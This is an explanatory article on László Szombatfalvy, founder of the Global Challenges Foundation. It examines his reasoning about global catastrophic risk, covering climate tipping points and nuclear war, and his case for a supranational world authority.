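# László Szombatfalvy's view of global risk and the founding of the Global Challenges Foundation

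## Who Szombatfalvy was and how he came to found the foundation

The Global Challenges Foundation is a non-profit organisation in Stockholm that works on the largest dangers facing humanity and on the international institutions that might reduce them. László Szombatfalvy (1927–2022), a Hungarian-born Swedish investor and author, founded it in 2012 with a gift of 500 million Swedish kronor (SEK), about 74 million US dollars at that year's average exchange rate. The foundation's *Anja Olin Pape appointed new Executive Director of GCF* (2026) lists climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence among these dangers.

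A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would kill or gravely harm people worldwide, such as a nuclear war between great powers. An earthquake does not qualify, however many people it kills, because the damage stays in one region. A supranational body is an institution whose decisions bind states, including those that disagree. Most international organisations lack that power, and a treaty binds only the governments that join it. The European Union has it within limits, since on many subjects a majority of member states can adopt a law that the outvoted ones must also follow. In his short 2009 book *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*, Szombatfalvy argued that humanity runs risks it would never accept in other fields and that only a supranational body could reduce them. The foundation grew out of that book, though his interest in the subject was much older.

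### From Budapest to the Stockholm stock market

Szombatfalvy was born in Budapest on 9 October 1927. He began to study law after the Second World War but soon switched to art because it was then the least politically sensitive branch of education, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. He then became a professional illusionist. In 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising against Soviet domination, he fled to Sweden. He arrived with nothing and took various jobs, including performing as a magician in the refugee camps.

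He went to business school in Sweden and later worked in the finance department of Shell's Swedish subsidiary. In the mid-1960s he began buying shares with about SEK 6,000, and in 1971 he resigned from Shell to trade full-time. By his sixtieth birthday, in October 1987, he had an estimated SEK 250 million and decided to stop actively managing his holdings. The worldwide stock market crash came ten days after his birthday, on 19 October. Accounts of his withdrawal are too imprecise to show whether he stopped before the crash.

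Admirers credit him with a return of 30 percent a year for 46 years, and much of his reputation as a judge of risk depends on that figure. At that rate, his first stake of SEK 6,000 would have grown to about SEK 1.05 billion, and Swedish journalists put his fortune in 2013 at one billion. The match is so close that someone probably calculated the percentage from his first stake and his final wealth. That calculation counts any savings from his salary as investment profit and leaves out whatever he spent or paid in tax.

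The average also combines two very different rates of growth. To go from SEK 6,000 to SEK 250 million in some 22 years, a fortune has to grow by about 60 percent a year, which is exceptional even with a generous allowance for savings. Reaching a billion by 2013 then required only about 5.5 percent a year, which is fairly ordinary. In the later years he had most of his money in one company, the listed property firm Castellum, in which he held ten million shares.

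In a 2014 book, Magnus Angenfelt, a former stock market analyst and hedge fund co-founder, placed Szombatfalvy third among the world's investors and first among Swedish ones. The Global Challenges Foundation counts him among the world's most successful private investors.

### How he priced risk in shares

Szombatfalvy became known in Sweden for a share valuation model that had no formula. He looked for low-risk companies that the market had undervalued, and he meant to hold their shares for a long time. He studied each company's business, industry and management, followed the market as a whole, and interviewed people who worked in it. He used this research to make an optimistic and a pessimistic long-term forecast of each company's dividend growth. He cared most about return on equity, a company's profit as a share of its owners' capital, because it limits how much a company can pay out and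 still grow.

In an invented example, a company has SEK 100 of equity per share and pays a dividend of SEK 5. If it earns 15 percent on its equity, it has SEK 10 left to reinvest after the dividend. Its equity then grows by 10 percent, and the dividend can grow at the same pace for as long as the return holds. If the company earns only 8 percent, it has SEK 3 left and growth drops to 3 percent. After twenty years, the dividend is about SEK 34 in the first case and SEK 9 in the second. An investor who relies on a single best guess doesn't see this gap. On this reading, a low-risk share is one whose price would still be tolerable if the pessimistic forecast came true.

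It is unclear how much weight he gave each forecast, and without a formula nobody else can repeat his valuations. His record is therefore better evidence of his own judgement than of a technique others could use. After turning from shares to the world's problems, Szombatfalvy wrote in his preface that he was "not a scientist" and had no deep knowledge of the separate fields he covered. He offered a "risk-oriented approach" and a way of organising general knowledge. He estimated the bad outcome separately, as he had when valuing shares.

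### A film against nuclear weapons

Szombatfalvy seems to have been concerned about the fate of the world before he left the market, a wealthy man, at sixty. In his foreword to Szombatfalvy's book, Anders Wijkman, a Swedish politician who had sat in the European Parliament and held a senior post at the United Nations, recalls a telephone call from him about thirty years earlier, when Wijkman was head of the Red Cross in Sweden. Szombatfalvy had a surprising plan. He wanted to help finance a feature film that would stir up opinion against nuclear weapons and "promote a new world order". He told Wijkman, "Cost is no problem," and said the film should be of high quality and made for cinemas all over the world.

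Szombatfalvy believed that the head of the Red Cross could persuade a director such as Ingmar Bergman to make the film. Wijkman tried but failed, and the film was never made. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan later met in Geneva, and the threat of nuclear war receded, at least for a while.

Wijkman places the call in the period when Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States. The two men were in power together only from January 1981 to November 1982, so Szombatfalvy must have made his offer around five years before he withdrew from the market. The story depends on the memory of Wijkman, a friend who was writing to recommend the book. But he took part in the conversation and spent time on the failed search for a director, which people don't usually misremember.

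The plan already combined the two concerns that would later define the foundation, a worldwide danger and the world's political order, and it relied on public opinion to bring about the change. Wijkman says the book was based on the same reasoning, that people who understood the risks would be far more willing to act and would put more pressure on politicians. When Szombatfalvy contacted him again, many years after the first call, they talked for hours about population, poverty, pollution and the climate. Szombatfalvy's list of dangers had grown, and he still wanted to reach a mass audience.

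### The book

Szombatfalvy wrote his preface in the middle of the global financial crisis, while governments were nationalising banks and central banks were cutting interest rates to just above zero. Although he had made his fortune in shares, he called the crisis relatively mild and much simpler to solve than some of the world's other problems. He explained that since leaving the stock market he had turned to questions far from company analysis, and that the more he learned, the more worried he became.

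He had in mind four "mega-problems", as he calls them: climate change, other environmental damage, political violence and poverty. Political violence is his term for war, genocide, terrorism and other organised violence with a political aim, and it includes the danger from weapons of mass destruction. He begins with three problems and makes climate change the fourth, mainly because it had become a political issue of the highest level. His background in company analysis shows in his vocabulary. He writes that the global community has come to resemble "a world enterprise", though an underdeveloped one that lacks the legal system, social security, universal education and environmental protection people expect within a country.

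He kept the text short so that more people would read it. For those who still lacked the time, he recommended a single diagram of the world's greatest problems, their causes and their effects. He thanked a friend, Björn Franzon, for going over the language of the Swedish original and helping with the structure.

Ekerlids, a Stockholm publisher, brought out the Swedish edition, *Vår tids största utmaningar*, in November 2009. Robert Skole's English translation followed in September 2010, along with a revised second edition in Swedish. A later English printing mentions the United Nations climate summit in Cancún, held in November and December 2010, so passages in the English text, particularly those on climate policy, may be ones Szombatfalvy added more than a year after the book first appeared. The Global Challenges Foundation now offers the book for download in six languages, including Chinese.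 Szombatfalvy also wrote a second book, on how people make moral decisions in everyday life.

### The gift of 2012

Three years after the book came out, Szombatfalvy gave SEK 500 million to promote its message through the Global Challenges Foundation. The foundation's purpose was to spread knowledge of the most pressing global risks and to stimulate discussion of better and fairer ways for the world to manage them. According to Swedish press reports, the sum was about half of everything he owned, which agrees with the estimate of one billion for his fortune. The foundation gives the sum in its own history but does not say whether he paid in cash or shares. Shares would have been an obvious choice, since most of his wealth was in Castellum.

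The organisation is a *stiftelse* under Swedish law, and Funnelfeedr, a commercial directory, lists it under its full name, *Stiftelsen Global Challenges Foundation*. A *stiftelse* has no members or owners. Under the Swedish Foundations Act of 1994, a founder creates one by setting property apart, under a written deed, to be managed lastingly as an independent fund for a stated purpose. The property then belongs to the foundation, and the board must use it for that purpose. This would appeal to a donor who worried about dangers that would outlast him, because the purpose would still bind the board after his death.

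The legal form also helps explain why sources disagree about when the foundation began. Some say Szombatfalvy started it in March 2013, while the foundation itself gives 2012, as does the Stockholm School of Economics, which later received a large donation from it. Funnelfeedr gives 2011 in one field and 2012 in its description, and the earlier year is probably a mistake. A *stiftelse* comes into being when the founder hands over the property, and registration with the county authorities follows. The Swedish press reported the gift in March 2013. Most likely, Szombatfalvy set up the foundation in 2012 and the public heard of it the following spring, although only the county register could confirm the exact day.

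Szombatfalvy chaired the board until he died on 10 August 2022. Sven-Ivan Sundqvist, a financial journalist, was certainly also a founding member. He served from 2012 until he left at his own request, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's announcement of his successor. His successor was Mats Andersson, then chief executive of the Fourth Swedish National Pension Fund, which invests part of the state pension system's reserves.

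It is less clear whether Johan Rockström, a scientist known for his work on global sustainability, sat on the first board. When Rockström moved from the board to an advisory post, the chair, Jan Andersson, said that Rockström had been "of decisive importance during the foundation's development from its start" (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025), which need not mean that he was a founding member of the board. A hostile blog post by Nordangard, *Scientific racism, malthusian elitism, and dangerous techno-utopian ideas*, gives a longer list of directors recruited partly from Szombatfalvy's friends in the investment world. It includes Rockström and Björn Franzon, the friend who had helped with the book. But it also includes Mats Andersson, who joined only as Sundqvist's replacement, so the list must mix early members with later ones.

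## Szombatfalvy's argument that humanity accepts far too much risk

Szombatfalvy gave his money to spread the argument that humanity accepts far too much risk of global disaster. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and they would stop flying if one flight in a thousand crashed. Yet they accept a much higher chance of disasters that would strike the whole world. He describes these dangers in the second chapter of his book and explains in the third how he measures them.

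### The four mega-problems

Szombatfalvy ranks his four mega-problems in two ways, one of which is by present suffering. Poverty comes first in that ranking because it kills more people and causes more misery than the other three combined. In his table of 2008 figures, yearly income per person is 38,719 US dollars in the countries with the richest 15 percent of the world's population and 472 dollars in those with the poorest 15 percent. People in the rich countries live 23 years longer.

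Climate change ranks first by the harm it could still cause, followed by other environmental damage and political violence. But a war with weapons of mass destruction could come sooner than the worst environmental disasters. The four problems also make one another worse. For example, drought deepens poverty, and water shortages can lead to war.

Szombatfalvy uses the ozone layer to show how a huge risk can go unnoticed. Industrial chlorine compounds damaged the layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and most countries banned them once researchers found the cause. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the problem, told a Swedish magazine that industry had chosen chlorine over bromine by "pure dumb luck". Bromine would have destroyed the layer over the whole globe.

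Nobody had weighed that risk because nobody knew about it. People do know about the danger of climate change, but Szombatfalvy complains that no one has published an estimate of how probable the great catastrophes are. He overstates this, since he relies on such an estimate in his next chapter.

### Damage, probability and the sick child

Szombatfalvy defines a risk as a potential damage and the probability that it will occur, which together make up the total risk. To assess a risk, one estimates both and weighs them against the sacrifice needed to remove or reduce it.

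When money can make good the damage, risk can be calculated by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and has a one-in-2,000 chance of burning down in any year. The risk is $200 a year, and an insurer would charge that plus its costs and profit. The insurer can rely on the average because it covers thousands of houses. Hanger-Kopp and Handmer, in *The need for a new narrative*, trace the modern concept of risk to the sharing of commercial losses, which fits Szombatfalvy's view that the formula is suited to losses that money can make good.

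He argues that the formula fails when nothing can replace what is lost. In his example, two parents in a rather poor country learn that their small daughter has a rare illness. It kills three in ten untreated children, but a very expensive treatment abroad cures it completely. The parents have no savings, so they borrow the money and live much more poorly for five years. Szombatfalvy asks what they would have done if the chance of death had been 5 percent, or only 1 percent. The mathematical risk falls to a sixth and then to a thirtieth, but hardly anyone believes the parents' willingness to pay would fall as far.

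In a second version, the treatment only lowers the chance of death, and he thinks the parents would still borrow. This version matters for the climate because he believes nobody can remove that risk entirely. He draws from such cases the general rule that when damage would be great and irreversible, any sacrifice smaller than the potential damage is reasonable unless the probability is negligible.

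### Where a probability becomes negligible

Szombatfalvy calls a probability negligible if it is so small that people in general act as if it were zero. He estimates how small that is from the accident rates travellers tolerate. Aircraft crashed about once per million flights in the years he studied. He guesses that the public would have accepted at most ten times as many crashes, or one in 100,000 flights. He makes a similar calculation from deaths and serious injuries on Swedish roads.

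Szombatfalvy calls the resulting limit unscientific but reasonable, and he applies it only to accidents that kill between one person and several hundred. He concedes that flying may be safe more because the technology is good than because the public tolerates little risk. The limit is therefore a guess about how much risk people would refuse, since accident figures show only how much they have accepted.

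### The method applied to the climate

Szombatfalvy breaks the climate problem into three questions: how much warming would set off a catastrophe, what concentration of greenhouse gases would cause that much warming, and what emissions would lead to that concentration. Each answer is uncertain, and the errors accumulate.

For the first question, Szombatfalvy drew on a survey by Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, which asked 43 scientists how likely warming was to push five parts of the climate system past a tipping point. He thought the complicated bar charts had kept the survey from getting the attention it deserved, so he turned them into a table of averages.

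| Event | Below 2.7 °C | 2.7–4.7 °C | 4.7–8.7 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf Stream slows by at least 80 percent | 6% | 17% | 34% |
| Greenland loses all or nearly all its ice | 20% | 43% | 67% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates | 18% | 29% | 49% |
| At least half the Amazon rainforest dies | 17% | 31% | 45% |
| El Niño periods become stronger and more common | 8% | 19% | 31% |

The bands give total warming by 2200. Kriegler and colleagues measured warming from the year 2000, and Szombatfalvy seems to have added 0.7 degrees for warming before then.

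Szombatfalvy counted a probability of zero for each expert who declined to give one or didn't think the event would be dangerous. For Greenland, 13 of the 15 experts gave figures. One of the other two considered the melting too far in the future, and the other thought it too slow to be dangerous, since it would take at least 600 years. Neither denied that it could happen. Counting them as zero was cautious, because without them his averages for Greenland would rise to about 23, 50 and 77 percent.

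He was less careful about what the percentages mean. The scientists had estimated the chance that the melting of Greenland's ice would become inevitable by 2200, but his table reads as if the ice might be gone by then. His averages also hide how unsure the scientists were. Each had given a lowest and a highest probability, and about a third of these ranges covered at least half the scale from zero to one. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that the scientists who volunteered may have been more worried than their peers.

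Even so, their most cautious calculation gives at least a 16 percent chance of triggering one or more of the five events if the world warms by 2 to 4 degrees after 2000, and at least a 56 percent chance if it warms by more. The same calculation gives a lower bound of zero for warming of less than 2 degrees. Szombatfalvy found the figures for this lowest band the most ominous, because governments were aiming for about that much warming, but those figures have the weakest support.

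The worst case in the book is runaway warming, in which thawing permafrost and seabed deposits release so much methane that the warming sustains itself. Most researchers avoided saying what temperature would start it, but Sergej Zimov, the head of a research station in Siberia, told the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that even two degrees might be enough. Szombatfalvy assumed that Zimov was far too pessimistic. He gave runaway warming only a small chance of starting early and used a bell curve to represent the critical temperature.

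He then combined this curve with three forecasts of long-term warming. Most of the figures came from the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, but one forecast was made by the United Nations climate panel in 2007. The forecasts differed widely. At 450 parts per million of greenhouse gases, one gave a range of 1.4 to 3.1 degrees of warming and another gave 0.8 to 6.4. All three led to a probability of runaway warming that he considered far from negligible, and he told readers to ignore the apparent precision and look at the order of magnitude.

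He argues that people can dismiss the danger only if they are almost certain that the experts are wrong. Suppose the experts put the chance of a climate catastrophe at one in 100, and a sceptic sees only a 1 percent chance that they are right. Multiplying the two gives one in 10,000, which is still ten times the highest crash rate Szombatfalvy thinks air passengers would accept.

This reasoning led him to reject the two-degree limit that governments had adopted as their goal. Nobody knows which temperature is safe, or exactly what emissions would keep the world below it, and a fixed limit gives the public a false sense of security. He wanted governments to minimise the risk by cutting emissions as far as they could without sacrificing more important interests. He left the public to decide through debate what those interests are, so his goal is harder to measure than the two-degree limit.

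### Nuclear weapons without a number

Szombatfalvy saw "little sense" in putting a figure on the probability of a third world war. He relied instead on two occasions when the world came close to one. In October 1962 the United States discovered that Cuba was about to finish launching pads for nuclear missiles. President John F. Kennedy threatened massive retaliation if anyone fired a missile from the island, and the Soviet Union backed down.

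On 26 September 1983, computers at a surveillance centre outside Moscow reported five American missiles heading for Soviet territory. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge, had orders to pass on the alarm, but he didn't because he reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a war with only five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm. Szombatfalvy believes that Petrov probably prevented a large-scale nuclear war, but no one can know this, since Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

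His refusal to give a number fits his method, which only requires judging whether the probability is negligible. To keep the chance of nuclear war below one in 100,000 over a century, the yearly chance would have to be below one in ten million. That is very hard to believe after two such crises within 21 years. Their peaceful endings are weak evidence that the safeguards work, because in Petrov's case the safeguard was one man's decision to ignore his instructions. Szombatfalvy concluded that the danger would last as long as states could go to war, and he based his case for a global legal order on that conclusion.

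### The trouble with infinite damage

Szombatfalvy writes that infinity multiplied by a tiny probability is still infinite. He means that probability hardly matters once the damage is large enough, and the foundation later used a similar idea for a category of risks with "infinite impact". Taken literally, this arithmetic undermines his argument. If the end of humanity is an infinite loss, a 50 percent chance of it is no worse than a 1 percent chance, because half of infinity and a hundredth of infinity are both infinite. Cutting emissions would then achieve nothing, and since every policy carries some tiny chance of ending the world, all options would be equally bad.

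His threshold solves part of the problem. Because he treats negligible probabilities as zero, nobody has to give up everything to prevent far-fetched dangers. Above the threshold, however, all options are still equally bad, which could suggest that lowering a probability isn't worth a great sacrifice. He calls that conclusion "completely wrong", but supports his objection only with the parents' intuition.

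Szombatfalvy's story of the sick child doesn't require her life to have infinite value, and he would do better to drop that claim. Parents who would borrow to remove a 1 percent chance of death value their daughter's life at more than a hundred times what the loan costs them, which is enormous but finite. They presumably also take her in the car, which they would never do if the slightest chance of her death outweighed every convenience.

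If Szombatfalvy treated the loss as very large but finite, he could multiply it by its probability and still get most of what he wants. Preventing a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would be worth a great deal, and preventing a 10 percent chance would be worth ten times as much. He would have to give up the rule that any sacrifice smaller than the damage is reasonable, but that rule is hard to defend anyway. It would justify a country spending $90 billion to avert a one-in-1,000 chance of losing something irreplaceable that it values at $100 billion.

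The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has made a similar case that needs neither infinity nor a fixed threshold. In a 2026 lecture, summarised in the Institute for Futures Studies' *The climate debate underestimates the risk of catastrophic outcomes*, he argued that decision-makers must take unlikely events into account if the consequences could be catastrophic. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks* presents much the same principle, also without needing a fixed threshold, and credits Szombatfalvy with stressing both probability and severity.

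### One trip and two centuries

Small risks add up when they are repeated. A person who takes 20 flights a year for 50 years takes 1,000 flights, so at one crash per million flights, the total risk of a crash is about one in 1,000. Car trips are more frequent, and at an illustrative rate of one death or serious injury per million trips, someone who makes 1,000 trips a year for 60 years faces a risk of about 6 percent.

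People accept much greater risks over a lifetime than the figures for single trips suggest. Szombatfalvy says that even on an optimistic estimate, a climate catastrophe is a thousand times more probable than a car accident, but he is comparing the risk of an accident on one car trip with the risk from a process that lasts for generations.

Whether his 20 percent risk for Greenland seems acceptable depends on the period used to measure it. Spread evenly over 200 years, it is about one in 900 per year, roughly a hundred times the crash rate he thinks passengers would accept. Per day, it is about one in 330,000, which is below that rate.

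He could reply that car accidents happen separately. Thousands of people die on the roads while society carries on, treats the injured and learns to build safer cars. A global catastrophe would strike everyone together, with nobody outside to help and no chance to try again. He drew his limit from accidents that kill at most a few hundred people, so the tolerable probability of harm to billions should be far lower. This is a good reason to worry more about the climate than about traffic, but it depends on the size of the damage, whereas his claim that the climate risk is a thousand times greater is only about probability.

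### What later climate research has done to his figures

Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025) set out to update the 2009 survey in *High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies*. They ran a simple climate model 5,000 times for each of five emissions paths, varying how strongly the climate reacts to greenhouse gases, and counted how often warming crossed the estimated thresholds of 16 parts of the climate system. On the path closest to current policies, with about 2.8 degrees of warming by 2100, the probability of triggering a tipping point averaged 62 percent across the 16 parts on their most conservative estimate. It was above 90 percent for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets.

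In his middle band, which starts at 2.7 degrees, Szombatfalvy put the probability of tipping at 43 percent for the Greenland ice sheet and 29 percent for West Antarctica. These figures now look low, although the newer estimates cover the period to 2500 and depend on thresholds that scientists know only roughly. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) places Greenland's threshold between 0.8 and 3 degrees and cites numerous studies suggesting that the ice sheet is very close to it or already past it. With much lower emissions, the average probability calculated by Deutloff and colleagues drops to 26 percent. This supports Szombatfalvy's advice to keep cutting emissions even without a known safe limit.

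The evidence is thinner for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that includes the Gulf Stream. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) describes the probability of its collapse as "poorly constrained". In one model study with moderate emissions, Romanou and colleagues saw a lasting collapse in two of ten runs, which suggests a probability of 20 percent. But even if the model is perfect, that result is statistically compatible with anything from about 3 to 56 percent. A 3 percent chance would still be high enough to support Szombatfalvy's argument.

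The idea of runaway warming has held up much worse. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for the latest scientific assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, thawing permafrost will add to global warming but not enough to cause runaway warming. Models project that permafrost will release gases equivalent to between 14 and 175 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for each degree of warming, compared with the roughly 40 billion tonnes that human activity released in 2019. Frozen methane under the sea is a smaller worry, because heat takes millennia to reach it and most of the released gas would turn into carbon dioxide before reaching the air.

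The process dies down because each round of warming adds less than the one before. Carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 degrees per thousand billion tonnes, so by a rough calculation even 175 billion tonnes would add only about 0.08 degrees. That warmth would thaw a little more soil, which would add less than 0.01 degrees. In a runaway, each round would add at least as much as the one before. A warmer planet also loses more heat to space, and CLICCS's *The Planck response and the stabilization of the global surface temperature* treats this as the dominant feedback in the climate system. Deutloff and colleagues found that tipping points in the permafrost and the Amazon together would add about 0.2 degrees on the current-policy path, with a 5 percent chance of roughly 0.9 degrees or more.

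Szombatfalvy could apply his argument against sceptics to the IPCC and say that its scientists might be wrong, but that reasoning would keep any imaginable disaster above his threshold, since no theory is completely certain. His own estimate also assumed that a critical temperature exists, and the models don't show one. He could more safely reply that permafrost is dangerous even without a runaway. Woodwell Climate's *Review of permafrost science in IPCC’s AR6 WG1* reports that thaw increases in step with warming, so every delay in cutting emissions releases more carbon.

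That reply weakens his argument, because he had combined the high probabilities of tipping points such as Greenland's with the far greater damage of human extinction. The evidence for the tipping points has grown stronger, while the case for runaway warming has largely collapsed. If Greenland lost all its ice, the sea would rise by about 7 metres and hundreds of millions of people would have to leave the coasts. This would be a worldwide catastrophe, but it would happen over centuries and humanity would survive.

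He was also too pessimistic when he wrote that the risks would remain even if emissions stopped. His warming figures assume that the concentration of greenhouse gases stays constant. The IPCC expects the concentration of carbon dioxide to fall gradually once net emissions reach zero, because the oceans and land absorb part of the excess. Past emissions have therefore committed the world to less warming than his table implies. But some damage would continue, above all sea level rise.

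The panel's carbon budgets partly answer his objection to temperature limits, because they give the probability of staying within each limit. From the start of 2020, humanity could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and have an even chance of staying within 1.5 degrees, or 400 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance. A government that adopts such a budget can no longer pretend that warming is certain to stay within the limit. But even the stricter budget leaves a one-in-three chance of exceeding it, and Szombatfalvy could fairly object that people would not board a plane with those odds.

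## Szombatfalvy's case for a world decision-making body, and the case against it

Szombatfalvy traces the four mega-problems to three causes: a growing population, states with too much sovereignty, and a public that misjudges the danger. Sovereignty is a state's right to decide its own affairs without a higher authority. He calls the causes invisible because politicians seldom discuss them, and he thinks they also obstruct any solution.

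### Three causes

In his account, population growth makes all four problems worse. More people need more energy and farmland, so forests disappear and emissions rise. A small farm may support one family but not the families of all the children who inherit it, so some become poorer and others move to shanty towns. People also fight over scarce resources, and he gives the genocide in Rwanda as an example.

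He adds that shortages usually grow faster than the population. For example, if a hypothetical district of 1,000 people has enough water for 900 and its population grows by 10 percent, the number without water doubles from 100 to 200.

Sovereignty allows a government to treat burning coal or clearing rainforest as its own business, although the damage reaches everyone. With no authority above them, states must rely on voluntary agreements. Szombatfalvy complains that talks on these agreements drag on while the problems grow, that each delegation defends its national interest, and that nobody can punish a state for breaking an agreement.

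Szombatfalvy blames poor understanding of risk on politicians as well as the public. Politicians play down dangers they could avert only through unpopular measures. Many people feel safe because no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945, or trust that economic growth and new technology will solve everything. He thinks voters must understand the risks before any government is politically able to give up sovereignty, so persuading the public comes first in his plan, as it did when he tried to finance a film.

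### From global problems to a world authority

Szombatfalvy argues that only global action can solve global problems, that global action requires global decisions, and that only a supranational body can make such decisions. He adds that no effective body of this kind exists. The doubtful claim is that only a supranational body can make global decisions, because governments also make decisions together by treaty.

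His remarks on business suggest why treaties might fail. A company that pays to protect nature may lose out to competitors that don't, so he wants environmental taxes and bans to apply equally in all countries. States face a similar problem. In a simple example, 100 equal countries can each spend $1 billion on cutting emissions, and each country's effort produces benefits worth $3 billion, spread evenly over all 100. A country that acts alone pays $1 billion and gets back $30 million. If they all act, each pays $1 billion and gets back $3 billion, but any one of them would do better by letting the other 99 pay. A body that can bind and punish all the countries removes that temptation, which remains under a treaty they may ignore or leave.

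Szombatfalvy expected such a body to take many years to create, and he wanted leaders to keep negotiating in the meantime while they put serious resources into creating it. He thought that, at best, they might soon set up a supranational organisation for the climate alone. Failing that, and without a good deal of luck, he thought politicians could unite behind an effective climate programme only under pressure from a better-informed public, perhaps the young in particular, or after a major catastrophe unquestionably caused by climate change.

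### Why nuclear disarmament fails by itself

Szombatfalvy argues that in a world without nuclear weapons, the United States' conventional forces would make it far superior to every other country, so a state that distrusts American intentions can defend itself only by threatening to use nuclear weapons. He expects all attempts at nuclear disarmament to fail as long as one nuclear power distrusts those intentions.

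Szombatfalvy overstates his case when he writes that negotiations had produced no results. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and South Africa dismantled its bombs. But his reasoning helps explain why the nuclear powers kept so many warheads, and it applies to other rivals too. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons largely because India has much stronger conventional forces.

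Szombatfalvy concludes that only an end to all political violence would remove the danger. States would have to disarm completely and at the same time set up a global legal order to settle their disputes. He stresses that this would save money, whereas solving the other mega-problems could be expensive. By his figures, the world's aid to poor countries was only 7 percent of its military spending.

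But general disarmament has a similar difficulty, because a state that gives up its army early is defenseless against those that keep theirs. He quotes a joke that disarmament is like a party where nobody wants to be the first to arrive. To reassure states, a common force would have to exist before they disarmed and be strong enough to defeat any that cheated.

### The proposed global legal order

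In Szombatfalvy's proposal, a neutral supranational assembly would decide global and international questions. International courts would settle conflicts between states and, in some cases, between ethnic groups. A neutral law enforcement body would replace all national armed forces. He thought the obvious way to create these institutions was to reform the United Nations from its foundations.

Szombatfalvy wanted national states to remain and to lose only the freedom to do unjustified harm to important interests of other countries or of humanity. He did not want a world state modelled on the United States of America, because languages, cultures, economies and political systems differ too much. Members would not have to be democracies, since that condition would prevent talks with China from starting. He asked instead that leaders work for the long-term welfare of their people, but he didn't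 explain who would judge whether they did.

Szombatfalvy considered the disadvantages of such an order "almost non-existent". To critics who expected more bureaucracy and corruption, he replied that every state has both, yet nobody proposes abolishing the courts or the health service because of them. He compared the present world to a country without laws, courts or police, where more than one person in ten is chronically undernourished, and asked who would choose to live there.

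Szombatfalvy thought the assembly would need a "watertight" system to stop any state or group of states from using it for their own benefit, and he admitted that presumably no detailed proposal existed. He called this the most difficult real obstacle. The foundation later offered a prize for new governance models. If nobody could design a system that ruled out abuse, he wanted policymakers to take the one that came closest, compare its risks with those of keeping fully sovereign states, and adopt it only if its risks were obviously smaller.

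Even choosing a voting rule for such a body is hard. The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote. Under that rule, the 112 least populous of the world's 195 states would form a majority with only about 5 percent of its people, according to the tables at the back of Szombatfalvy's book. Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, points out in *Earth System Governance* (2025) that if votes were weighted by population, seven countries would have a majority: China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria.

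The European Union combines the two principles. Most of its laws need the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of its population. A world assembly could copy this rule so that small states could not outvote most of humanity. But each added requirement makes decisions easier to block, and a body with enough safeguards to satisfy every state could end up as slow as the negotiations it was meant to replace.

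### Whether treaties are enough

The ozone layer is the strongest counterexample to Szombatfalvy's argument, because sovereign states protected it by treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Every UN member had joined by 2009. Scientists expect the layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

He attributes this success to the imminent danger and the relatively low cost of the remedy, and stresses the luck that industry had chosen chlorine over bromine. The cost matters a great deal, since a small number of companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes, whereas in 2009 almost every part of the world economy depended on fossil fuels. The luck is less relevant to his case for a world authority. It gave governments time to act, but even a supranational body could not have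 banned the chemicals before anyone knew they were dangerous.

The ozone treaty also has stronger rules than his description of voluntary agreements suggests. It restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay outside, so those that refuse to join lose trade. Richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most industrialised members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on the list, and the decision binds those who voted against it. In practice, members have worked by consensus. Even so, governments accepted a supranational rule on one narrow point without giving up the rest of their sovereignty.

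Most environmental agreements have achieved much less. Biermann counts more than 1,300 and concludes that "nothing has really worked so far", which is unfair to the ozone treaty. He has firmer evidence on the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that UN members adopted in 2015. He and about 60 colleagues reviewed 3,000 studies of the goals' political effects and found hardly any change in laws, institutions or funding. He also criticises decision-making by consensus, which lets any one of more than 190 countries block a decision. President Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement illustrates Szombatfalvy's complaint that nothing holds a government to its promises.

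Jonas Tallberg and three other political scientists reached a milder verdict in a 2023 report for the Swedish research organisation SNS. According to Leiden University's summary, *Academics call for more powers for international organisations*, these organisations have achieved good results in areas such as security, trade and human rights, but their powers are too weak for the largest problems, and member states have become less willing to accept binding rules. The researchers think more coercive measures would improve compliance. They contrast the UN climate convention with the European Union, whose members are legally bound to reach climate neutrality by 2050 but account for only about 10 percent of the world's emissions. Their three strategies for reform are to make the system more supranational, to strengthen existing organisations, and to involve business and civil society more closely.

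These findings support Szombatfalvy's diagnosis, but his remedy requires states to create a supranational body by treaty, and those that refuse to be bound on carbon emissions are unlikely to agree to be bound on everything. He could answer that one large bargain is sometimes easier to reach than many small ones. A government may accept majority rule, even though it will lose some votes, because it expects to gain overall. The members of the European Union made roughly that bargain, but they began as six neighbouring democracies, while Szombatfalvy wanted an order that would include the whole world and have no democratic test for membership.

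Biermann considers the idea of a universal order outdated, at least for now, and proposes coalitions of willing countries. He also points to Article 22 of the UN Charter, which allows the General Assembly to set up new bodies by majority vote, without American consent. These could include a world parliamentary assembly or a council for the whole planetary environment. However, most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and the Assembly cannot give a new body a power over member states that it lacks itself. The new body could therefore express the majority's position without binding the states that disagree.

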